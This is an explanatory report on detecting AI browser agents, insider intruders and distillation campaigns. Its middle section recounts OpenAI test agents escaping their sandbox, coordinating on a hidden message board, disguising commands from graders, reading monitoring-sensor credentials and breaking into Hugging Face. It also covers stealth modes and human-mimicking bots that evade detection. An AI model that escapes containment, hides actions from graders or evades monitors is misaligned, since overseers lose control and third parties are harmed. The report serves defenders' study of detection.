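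Even familiar agents are harder to recognise when they do unfamiliar jobs. The researchers trained a behavioural classifier on two of the three jobs and tested it on the third, and its F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the job. Because this score averages over eight categories, it doesn't separate confusion between agents and people from confusion between two agents. Adding browser features raised F1 to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the same computers appeared in both the training and the test data, which made this an easy test of those features.

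To stop an agent, a website has to detect it before it finishes its task. The behavioural classifier needed about three minutes of a visit to reach its best performance, and most of the agents had usually finished by then. Adding browser features cut this to about one minute.

### CAPTCHAs and other tests at the door

Many websites test visitors before letting them in. The best-known test is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Programs have been solving the older kinds, such as distorted text, for years. Newer versions often show no puzzle and score the visitor in the background, using data such as pointer movement, cookies and browsing history.

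Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six AI agents against current defences in January and February 2026. They built ten versions of a simple website with a form. One had no protection, seven had one kind of defence each, and two combined several.

Three of the defences stopped none of the agents: a file containing a request for bots to stay away, a filter that rejects programs that identify themselves as bots, and Anubis, which makes each visitor's browser do a short calculation. The other four had mixed results. In the table, reCAPTCHA v3 is Google's background scoring system, Prosopo is an open-source CAPTCHA, Turnstile is Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, and the last column covers Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools.

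| Agent, without stealth mode | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5 model) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (Opus 4.5 model) | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Browser Use | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
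| Skyvern | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cloudflare's bot blocking also let through basic download tools that openly identified themselves. This was probably because the researchers ran them from university IP addresses with a good reputation. The same tools might have been blocked if run from a commercial data centre.

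The researchers counted 20 attempts as blocked because Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA, citing rules against getting round human-verification systems. These blocks resulted from a rule that Anthropic had set for its model, and don't show that the defence recognised an agent. A website can't count on every developer to set such a rule, and Claude for Chrome solved the same CAPTCHA on other attempts.

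Some agents behaved oddly once they were stuck. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly, or went to Prosopo's own website and tried to open an account with made-up details. ChatGPT Agent sometimes went to other versions of the test site and clicked buttons there. Such behaviour would be easy to spot in a log, even before the visitor got in.

Crawl4AI and Browser Use also offer "stealth" modes meant to make them harder to detect. Both failed reCAPTCHA v3 with these modes on, though they had passed it with them off. The modes changed some browser details but not others, and the mismatches were a clue that the browser was automated. One mode reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in the web standard. Browser Use's stealth mode also connected from IP addresses with a poor reputation.

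Several agents got past the defences, but Fayolle and colleagues could still tell them apart afterwards. They trained classifiers to name the tool behind each visit or identify the visitor as a person. The classifiers were right 60% of the time using the visitor's network address and provider, and 45% of the time using the opening message of the encrypted connection, which lists the options that the visitor's software supports. They were right 93% of the time using browser features, and 99.3% using all three together.

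Agents that run in a company's cloud were the easiest to recognise, because their visits all come from very similar machines. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and an unusual screen size. Wang and colleagues found the same two values, so this clue, at least, does not depend on one laboratory's set-up. Agents on the user's own computer share its network address and often its connection settings, so a website has only browser features to identify them by.

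Wang and colleagues consider browser features insufficient by themselves, but Fayolle and colleagues relied mostly on them to detect agents. The difference probably comes from what each team collected. Fayolle's team recorded more details, including permission settings and a flag that some automation tools leave switched on, and tested a different mix of agents. However, their human data comes from only 40 visits, which they made themselves on two Linux computers. Using the same machines for people and agents is a good control for hardware, but it reveals very little about how varied real visitors are.

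Online surveys have a similar problem, because researchers often pay for each completed questionnaire. Researchers include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that careless respondents and simple bots get wrong. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood in the journal PNAS, described an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. The AI respondent kept its answers consistent with an invented person's age, education and background, and imitated human reading times, mouse movement and typing mistakes.

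Attention checks were designed to catch people who weren't reading, so they are poorly suited to catching a language model, which processes every question. Westwood's AI respondent also imitates how people read, type and move a mouse, which matters more to websites. The agents in the fingerprinting studies mostly didn't attempt this, so the near-perfect detection rates in those studies may not apply to a respondent like Westwood's.

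### How far to trust the near-perfect scores

In Choudhary and colleagues' Munich data, the people were solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents were filling in forms, logging in and reading Wikipedia. A classifier could therefore have separated the two groups by task alone. The researchers checked this by removing features that obviously depend on the task, such as typing speed and scrolling, and the classifiers still identified every agent.

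That check helps, but it left in the rate of mouse movement, which also depends on the task. People move the mouse almost constantly when solving a visual CAPTCHA, but may not touch it for a minute when reading an encyclopedia article. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because their students and agents did the same tasks, and again no agent left a pointer trail.

The number of predictions in the Munich study also overstates the strength of its evidence. Choudhary and colleagues report no missed agents in 22,990 predictions, and calculate that the true detection rate is at least 99.98%. But the predictions aren't independent, because they come from scoring 2,299 sessions ten times, once for each training run. Those sessions also include all 1,025 undisguised ones, and each run apparently trained on about 70% of these. The 1,274 disguised sessions are a fairer test,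 and finding no misses among them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.2%. That is still excellent, but it applies to one model using one control program on ten tasks.

In the student experiment, Wang and colleagues describe an 80–20 split of the data but do not say that they kept each student's visits on one side of it. If they split the visits at random, almost every student in the test set also appeared in the training set. For a student with nine visits, one of them in the test set, the chance that the other eight were all in the test set too would be 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 400,000. The classifier could then have recognised particular students, or their laptops, instead of human behaviour in general.

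This probably makes little difference for typical visitors, since an agent without a pointer trail looks different from almost every mouse user. It matters more for people who use a computer in an unusual way, because the test would then include almost no one whose habits the classifier had not been trained on.

The human test sets were also too small to measure rare errors. The test set included about 109 of the students' visits, and the combined classifier misjudged none of them. Even if every visit had come from a different person, this result would be compatible with a classifier that mistakes up to 2.7% of people for agents. On a site with a million human visits a day, that would mean up to 27,000 misjudged visits daily. To establish that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need roughly 30,000 independent human visits with no errors.

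The Munich classifiers mistook no people for agents, but the main versions mistook between 0.7% and 1.5% of people for conventional bots, which many sites block outright. The study used simulated bots, and the researchers designed some of them to resemble people, so the rate on a real site could be higher or lower. At 1%, a site that blocks such bots and gets a million human visits a day would turn away 10,000 of those visits. If agents make up only a small part of the traffic, a large share of the site's alarms would also be false, because of the base-rate problem Axelsson described.

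An average error rate can hide which users the errors affect. Many blind people use a screen reader and navigate pages by keyboard, and people with limited hand movement may use voice control or a switch. During their visits, the pointer may not move, focus may jump from one element to the next, and text may appear all at once. Password managers also fill in or paste text for many ordinary users. In Wang and colleagues' combined classifier, the two most important behavioural features were whether the visitor had pasted anything and how much the pointer's path curved.

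If 1% of a site's visitors used such tools and a detector flagged half of them but nobody else, half of the people who rely on these tools would be unable to use the site, even though the overall false-positive rate would be only 0.5%. The studies drew their human data from undergraduates, people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, and two researchers' computers, so they don't provide an estimate of how often this would happen. Offering flagged visitors a CAPTCHA as a second chance may not help much, since some of the same people find CAPTCHAs hard to use.

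### If agents change how they click

Choudhary and colleagues expect, but did not test, that an agent would probably evade their detector if its clicks and keystrokes reached the browser through the computer's operating system, as a person's do. Some agents already operate a whole desktop this way for reasons unrelated to evading detection, so detectors that rely on traces of browser automation could become less useful.

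That would leave the model's own behaviour: what it clicks, in what order, and how long it waits. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reveals in *Known By Their Actions*. They connected 14 models to a browser through the same control software, gave them research questions on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, and recorded 41 features of what each model did. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the model behind each visit.

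Averaged over all 14 models in the paper, F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, where guessing would give about 7%. The paper's headline F1 of 96% is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks. The most useful features measured timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. More capable models were neither easier nor harder to identify.

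This is compatible with the Munich result, in which the rhythm features were unnecessary. The traces of control software may be so strong that a detector needs nothing else to separate agents from people. When the software is held constant, the models' own habits become visible.

It is still unclear whether those habits would also separate agents from people. Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed the website already knew the visitor was an agent, and they included no human traffic. It seems plausible that long pauses followed by quick, purposeful actions would look unusual, but this clue would weaken as models take less time to decide.

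Timing is also easy to change. When the researchers added random delays between a model's actions, a classifier trained on normal visits became much less accurate. After retraining on delayed visits, it regained most of the lost accuracy by relying more on where and what the models clicked. Telling the models to follow a standard browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after the classifier was retrained on visits that followed the procedure.

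So a website could keep up with such changes, but only if it keeps collecting labelled examples. The fingerprints do not travel well:

| What changed between training and testing | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73–79% |
| A different set of tasks on the same website | 41–56% |
| A different website | 26–30% |
| Different control software (six models, so guessing gives 17%) | 10–21% |

Training on a mixture of both kinds of control software restored F1 to between 74% and 81%. Retraining takes about three seconds, but collecting the full set of examples took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. That is cheap for a large retailer, but a small website would probably have to buy the service from someone else. The classifier also works poorly on short visits, scoring only 27% after 10 recorded events, such as clicks and scrolls, and reaching 72% after about 100.

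Classifiers have more trouble with models missing from their training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier ranked that model's visits as less familiar than visits from known models. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best score was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A website could therefore mistake a new agent for one it has already approved.

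Accurate fingerprinting could also put users at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues treat the website as the potential attacker. An operator who knows which model is visiting could choose a prompt injection that works on that model, or show the model misleading content that other visitors never see.

### A recognised agent may still be allowed

Wang and colleagues' measurements make it believable that Amazon's engineers could isolate Comet's activity, as Amazon says they did. In the tests, Comet pasted its text and left no trail of pointer movements. Its browser fingerprint also differed from those of the other agents on the same computers, in the measured size of its text on a Mac and in the list of installed fonts on Windows.

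Recognising Comet did not settle whether it may shop at Amazon, and Amazon and Perplexity are still disputing that in court. Better fingerprints would help Amazon enforce a ban if it wins the case, but they don't affect whether it should win.

They also would not identify a fraudulent purchase. If a shopper uses Comet to buy a birthday present and a thief uses it to spend money from a stolen account, the typing, clicks and browser details could be identical. Some agents now sign their requests cryptographically, which can confirm whose product is visiting but not what its user intends. To tell the two purchases apart, the store would have to check whether the account has bought such things before, where the parcel is going, and whether someone changed the password an hour earlier.

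## Can behaviour analytics catch an intruder who uses valid credentials?

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) products automatically check activity on an employer's network against each account's history. They can catch an intruder who has a valid password if the intruder uses the account for things its owner doesn't normally do. It is harder to say how often they succeed, because the most complete figures come from artificial data and the number of missed intruders on live networks is rarely known. An alarm also achieves little unless someone acts on it. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had alarms that pointed to the agents, but staff lost much of the available time after those alarms had gone off.

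### Own past, peers and sequences

A UEBA product usually starts by comparing an account with its own past. For a quantity such as daily look-ups, it can use the score described earlier, which counts standard deviations from the average. Many useful features are not quantities, however. A server name or a country can't be averaged, so the product estimates how probable the event is for this account and scores it by its surprise:

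surprise = −ln(probability)

Suppose that on 2 of the last 120 working days, a clerk's account connected to a server it had never used before. The chance of this happening on a given day is then roughly 1 in 60, so it scores 4.1. Something that happens on half of all days scores only 0.7.

This comparison goes wrong when everyone's work changes at once. If a court deadline sends the whole team to the files, a clerk who normally opens 40 records may open 64, which scores 4 against her own past. UEBA products therefore also compare accounts with their peers. If her team averaged 61 that day with a standard deviation of 5, her 64 look-ups score only 0.6. Peer comparison also helps with an account that someone has misused since it was created, because the account has no history of legitimate use to compare against. But it needs a group of people who do similar work, which an office's only archivist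 doesn't have.

Neither comparison includes the order of actions unless the product scores sequences. Suppose that after opening a record, a clerk adds a note 60% of the time, opens another record 39% of the time and exports it 1% of the time. If surprise is the negative natural log of an action's probability, her average is about 0.7 per step. An agent that exports every record scores 4.6 at each export, even if it opens exactly 40 records a day. An agent that copies the text from the screen and adds a plausible note would produce no unusual step.

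Some products use a neural network called an autoencoder for this. It is trained only on normal sequences, which it learns to compress and then reconstruct. It therefore reconstructs unfamiliar sequences badly, and the size of the error is the score.

A product typically combines such scores and ranks the accounts so that analysts can start with the highest. An outsider with a stolen password is likely to rank fairly high at first, because the outsider has to explore the network to find anything worth taking and the clerk never needs to. An employee who decides to steal, or an agent that has watched that employee work, has less need to explore because they already know where everything is.

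*HBEE* (2026) tests the assumption behind behaviour analytics that an authorised user who acts against the organisation leaves a different pattern from their colleagues. It simulated a workplace in which language models played the staff. An insider that adapted its behaviour to avoid discovery drew less suspicion from its colleagues than a randomly chosen innocent colleague did. Its UEBA rank did not differ detectably from that of an insider that took no precautions.

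That is a bigger concern for companies that rely on staff to report odd behaviour than for those that rely on UEBA. But it is only mildly reassuring about UEBA, because two insiders can have the same rank without either being near the top. The simulation is also not calibrated to how people in real organisations communicate.

### What the insider-threat tests found

To measure a detection rate, researchers need logs in which they know every harmful case. Companies seldom have such logs and are reluctant to share them, so many researchers use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Its widely used release r4.2 contains about 17 months of software-generated logins, emails, web visits, file copies and USB connections for 1,000 imaginary employees, 70 of whom follow one of three harmful scripts. In one script, an employee who has never worked late starts logging in after hours, copies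 data to a USB drive and uploads it to a leak site.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports one of the more informative results on this release because it scores whole accounts as well as single days. Its system combines evidence from several kinds of log and caught 81.4% of the insiders with a precision of 57.6%. Those rates correspond to catching 57 of the 70 insiders and flagging 42 innocent employees. The list of 99 names would be very useful to an investigator because more than half of them would be insiders.

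*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) tried the sequence approach, using an autoencoder on logs of user sessions. The autoencoder caught every harmful session, but its precision was 54%. Its accuracy was 95.7%, and since it missed no harmful sessions, the 4.3% of sessions it misclassified were all false alarms. Harmful sessions must therefore have made up about 5% of the total.

A Microsoft evaluation, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), used live networks instead. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from an AI agent that looks for threats in security logs, and 80.1% of the alerts were right.

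| Evaluation | Data | Share of harmful cases | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* | CERT r4.2, synthetic, scored by account | 7% of accounts (1.26% of account-days) | 81.4% | 57.6% |
| *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* | User session logs, scored by session | About 5% of sessions | 100% | 54% |
| *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* | Live alerts that customers graded | Unknown | Can't be computed from graded alerts | 80.1% |

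The Microsoft figure is the most realistic of the three, but it covers only the alerts that customers chose to grade, so it leaves out intrusions that raised no alert. The agent also examined security incidents, not all network activity, and raised alerts in 15% of the incidents it investigated. Attacks are presumably much more common in incidents than in ordinary traffic, which makes high precision easier to reach. The ten organisations that graded the most alerts supplied only 23% of the graded alerts, so large customers did not dominate the result.

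Alerts about an attacker's first entry had the lowest precision, at 72.9%, compared with 81.0% for alerts about what attackers did once inside. Microsoft says this is because early signals come with little context and can resemble a harmless but unusual login. Stolen passwords are a particular problem because a midnight login from a hotel could be a thief or a clerk on holiday, and there may be no way to tell until the account does something else.

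### Why CERT scores don't carry over to a live network

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* wrongly calls CERT a "real enterprise insider-threat dataset". A buyer who believes this would expect similar precision in their own company. In CERT r4.2, 7% of employees are malicious insiders, and the system wrongly flagged 42 of the 930 innocent employees, or 4.5%. In a company of 1,000 with a single malicious insider, the same error rates would produce about 45 false alarms and a precision below 2%.

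Even the 4.5% may not hold in a real workplace, because simulated employees are easier to predict than real ones. Real employees change teams, cover for sick colleagues, share logins against the rules and start using new software mid-year. Each change widens the range of normal behaviour, but a data generator reproduces only the kinds of change its designers thought of.

The harmful cases in the CERT dataset follow only three scripts, so a detector can score well by learning what those scripts have in common, such as heavy use of USB drives. The insiders in CERT also don't react to the detector. An AI agent that reads files through a web interface at the account's normal pace resembles none of them, so a high score on CERT is almost no evidence that a detector would catch it.

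It is also hard to tell which of the methods tested on CERT is best. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) reviewed earlier work on the dataset and found that researchers use different measures, or different names for the same one. Some set an "investigation budget", the number of cases an analyst has time to check, and report how many insiders are among those cases. Others report ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one.

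A useless detector can have an excellent ROC-AUC. If it ranks one harmful account-day above 99% of 100,000 harmless ones, its ROC-AUC is 0.99, but an analyst working down the ranking would have to check 1,000 harmless account-days before reaching the harmful one. The paper therefore prefers a measure that is based on precision and detection rate and drops sharply in such a case.

Studies also differ in the unit they score. *Chimera* (2025), which uses language-model agents to simulate insiders, scores each log entry separately. An insider who leaves 500 entries counts 500 times, so a detector that catches that person and misses four quieter ones could still have a high detection rate. Scores by account are much more useful to an investigator who wants to identify the insiders.

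### How long intruders go unnoticed

Incident investigators provide a different kind of evidence because they work backwards from real intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, up from 43%. In the rest, it learned of the intrusion from outside, for example from the police, another company or a ransom note.

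The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities. These workers are especially hard for UEBA to detect because the employer issued their credentials. Comparing such a worker with their own past achieves little, since the baseline has reflected their behaviour since the first day, and if they do the job competently, they may also look normal next to their peers.

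These medians include only detected intrusions, so the true figures could be higher. They also include intrusions that did not use valid credentials. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the recent rise to intruders who hide in edge devices, such as routers, that often lack standard monitoring, and no baseline can help where a company collects no data.

Old logs may also be deleted before an alarm comes. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days. In the records office, the test based on look-up volume needed about 71 working days, or roughly 100 calendar days. A system could keep its running score after deleting the logs, but the analyst would have no records from the first days to examine.

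Other intruders move too fast for a daily score to catch. Criminal groups often break in and then hand their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Attackers also steal session cookies and long-lived access tokens, which let them act as a user who has already logged in, so a detector that concentrates on logins would have little evidence of them.

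### OpenAI's alarms, May to July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is unusually well documented because the company and OpenAI both published accounts and outside researchers examined the AI agents' records. According to its technical report, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some got out and looked for material that would help them pass.

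| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points to find open ones | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
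| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software service the agents shared | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's chronology lists no alert | The agents compromised part of Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to identity systems, which control who can access what | Responders began shutting down the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

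The alert of June 27 was correct, and responders found its source. They probably let the test continue because a hacking test seemed a good enough explanation for a port sweep. Analysts at the supercomputing centre described earlier had to dismiss many alerts for similar reasons, and they were usually right. Here, responders learned whose agents these were but not whether they were doing harm, and the agents had gained administrator control of the software service the day before.

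By July 5, the evidence was much stronger, and OpenAI responded to what it had found. But OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Other staff had seen the board in May, and the June 27 responders had also come across it. After the tests resumed, agents set up a new board within about a day.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials only after the July 19 alert, among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence included one of OpenAI's machine names. Neither company could easily have linked the break-in to OpenAI from its own logs. OpenAI publicly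 acknowledged its part on July 21, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported.

The link was discovered 23 days after the port-sweep alert and nine days after the first compromise at Hugging Face. On July 19, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

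### Hugging Face's alarms

The agents got into Hugging Face partly with valid credentials. OpenAI reports that on July 10 an agent found 14 working user credentials, all with upload permission, in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Once inside, the agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face's own machines. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

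Hugging Face's anomaly pipeline, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals. Correlation mattered because most of the signals were weak. Rob T. Lee, a former head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. He says that each of the agents' early probes fell below the level at which staff would investigate. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports Hugging Face's own explanation, that the noise from thousands of failed attempts hid the one that worked.

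The correlated alarm did not reach people quickly enough, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, which draws on the timeline in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Kaspersky also says that defences blocked many attempts over several days but nobody followed them up. Kaspersky sells security products and has an interest in such lessons, but its account fits Hugging Face's decision to change its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents did much of the damage on the weekend of July 11 and 12, and all three of OpenAI's alerts also came at weekends.

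The agents left traces even though their credentials were valid. Kaspersky notes that they used an internal machine's credentials from outside the network, and argues that a rule against this would be easy to write and raise few false alarms. That seems right, and it suggests UEBA should work better for machine accounts than for people's. A clerk may log in from home, a hotel or a new phone, whereas a server's account normally does a few fixed jobs from one place. Wagner and Soto found that defenders had the same advantage when a program's normal behaviour was narrow.

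### Missing, scattered and ignored signals

A company can miss an intruder because it has no signal, because nobody connects the signals it has, or because nobody acts on them. The records of both companies contain all three failures, and each failure needs a different remedy.

Signals were missing at Hugging Face when the agents used a single key to register 181 devices. According to Kaspersky, this triggered no alerts, although even a crude count of devices per key would have stood out. OpenAI's chronology has a similar gap between July 5 and July 19, which includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. Better features or more sensors could close such gaps. OpenAI has since added sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Lee also recommends fake credentials and systems, since agents cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. Because no employee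 has a reason to use a fake credential, an alarm from one is much more likely to be genuine.

OpenAI also had signals that nobody connected. One team knew about the message board in May and on-call staff learned of it in June, but the people who led the response in July did not know about it. They needed a record of the earlier alerts, linked to the same group of agents. More sensitive detectors would have added more separate alerts. Hugging Face's pipeline successfully linked weak signals in this way within one company.

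The June 27 alert is the clearest case of a warning that did not stop the activity it flagged. Someone investigated it and identified the agents, but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping that test might not have prevented the later attack, because other agents kept using the same services.

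If a serious alert pages OpenAI staff and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the test in June. However, each false alarm that takes longer than half an hour to clear now interrupts work, so the rule will be hard to keep unless the alerts are fairly precise.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. Hugging Face could not have used this method, because an outside agent's reasoning never appears in the victim's logs.

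### Agents that made little effort to hide

The agents in this incident were very noisy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. At OpenAI, the agents were so active that they brought down the service they were using, and the outage led to the second alert.

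The agents hid some things, mainly from the software they expected to grade their tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages in which an agent had made one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The two statements may refer to different records. The distinction matters for UEBA because an agent that can edit the logs can make them show a clerk's normal activity, whatever it actually did.

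Hugging Face's pipeline succeeded by combining many weak signals, but an intruder who carefully imitated a user would produce few of them. A single agent could have taken one of the 14 exposed credentials, logged in at the owner's usual hours and downloaded a few private files a week. It would have caused no port sweep or outage, and perhaps no failed logins. To notice it, Hugging Face would have needed to know in some detail what that user normally downloads, and many users of such a platform visit too rarely to establish a pattern.

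## How does an AI provider find misuse among customers who look ordinary?

An AI provider rarely learns much from a single customer's account. Providers have found their largest known misuse campaigns by linking accounts that looked ordinary individually and judging them as a group. Their reports don't include the number of innocent customers flagged by the same methods, so outsiders can't calculate the methods' precision.

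Telling machines from people helps a website but is of little use to an AI provider, because providers invite customers to connect their own software. Anthropic, for example, expects some customers' programs to send requests to its Claude models all day. A provider also sees only the requests and the answers, and the harm may depend on what the customer later does with the answers.

### About 690 exchanges per account

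Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic says they were using Claude for distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of tasks, saves its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

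Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That totals about 16.55 million, or about 690 per account. A programmer with an AI coding agent can send 690 requests in a few days, because the agent makes a new request at each step. A reviewer may not be able to spot misuse from the content either. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an ordinary customer could reasonably want.

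There is a lot of variation around the average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Later disclosures include the dates needed to calculate daily rates. The table's first row comes from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, as described in the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). The other rows come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

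| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

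In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a whole company. These checks might have caught Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day, but they would be unlikely to catch an account that sends six requests a day.

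### Link, group, score

To detect misuse across accounts, a provider first looks for links between them. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical traffic patterns and were active at coordinated times. Network addresses, technical details attached to each request, and prompts built from the same template can also link accounts. The provider then groups linked accounts and scores each group as if it were a single customer. Anthropic names the signals it uses but not the rules for combining them, so the following example is invented.

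Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and one campaign controls 50 of them. On a typical day, 10% of ordinary accounts send a long run of near-identical prompts, as a shop might when writing product descriptions, and 30% of the campaign's accounts do the same. If the provider's staff review every account that does this, they will open about 10,000 accounts to find 15 that belong to the campaign.

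Suppose the provider notices that the 50 accounts share a few payment cards and start work in the same minute each morning. Among 50 ordinary accounts, about 5 would send repetitive prompts that day, but 15 of these do. If ordinary accounts act independently, the chance of seeing 15 or more is about 1 in 14,000. If the provider divides all its customers into 2,000 groups of 50 and scores them daily, it should expect a false alarm about once a week.

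Weak evidence adds up across accounts, as it did across days in the records office, but the provider can collect it all in one day.

Ordinary customers don't always act independently, though. A marketing agency might give 50 employees the same company card and the same prompt template. Their prompts would be repetitive, so the agency would score higher than the campaign. A high score is good evidence of coordination, but someone still has to check whether it is legitimate.

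A false link can do more damage. Providers often group accounts in chains, so if account A shares a card with B, and B shares a network address with C, all three end up together. Suppose one of the campaign's accounts connects through a university network whose address 150 other customers share. The group now has 200 accounts. About 30 of them send repetitive prompts, compared with 20 in an ordinary group of that size, and the chance of an innocent group having that many rises to about 1 in 60. The provider could easily dismiss the group and miss the campaign. If it bans the group instead, three quarters of the people who lose access are innocent.

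A sensible provider would treat a shared payment card as much stronger evidence than a shared university address, and would require at least two kinds of link before grouping accounts. But stricter linking rules make it easier for a campaign to split into groups too small to notice.

### Networks that mix in other people's requests

The companies generally reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models from large pools of accounts. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

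In the invented example, suppose mixing cuts the share of accounts with repetitive prompts from 30% to 12%. A group of 50 would then average 6 such accounts a day, compared with 5 in an ordinary group, and the provider could not tell the two groups apart. Across all 20,000 accounts, however, the provider would see about 2,400 instead of the 2,000 expected from ordinary accounts, a difference of more than nine standard deviations. Because mixing hides small parts of a network far better than the whole, the operator's main protection is to prevent the provider from linking the accounts.

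According to the September disclosure, one of Alibaba's two main pools had nearly 5,000 accounts and used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to the other pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying the network did not show which company had made a particular request. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This should make bans more effective, but presumably it leaves some accounts running during the investigation.

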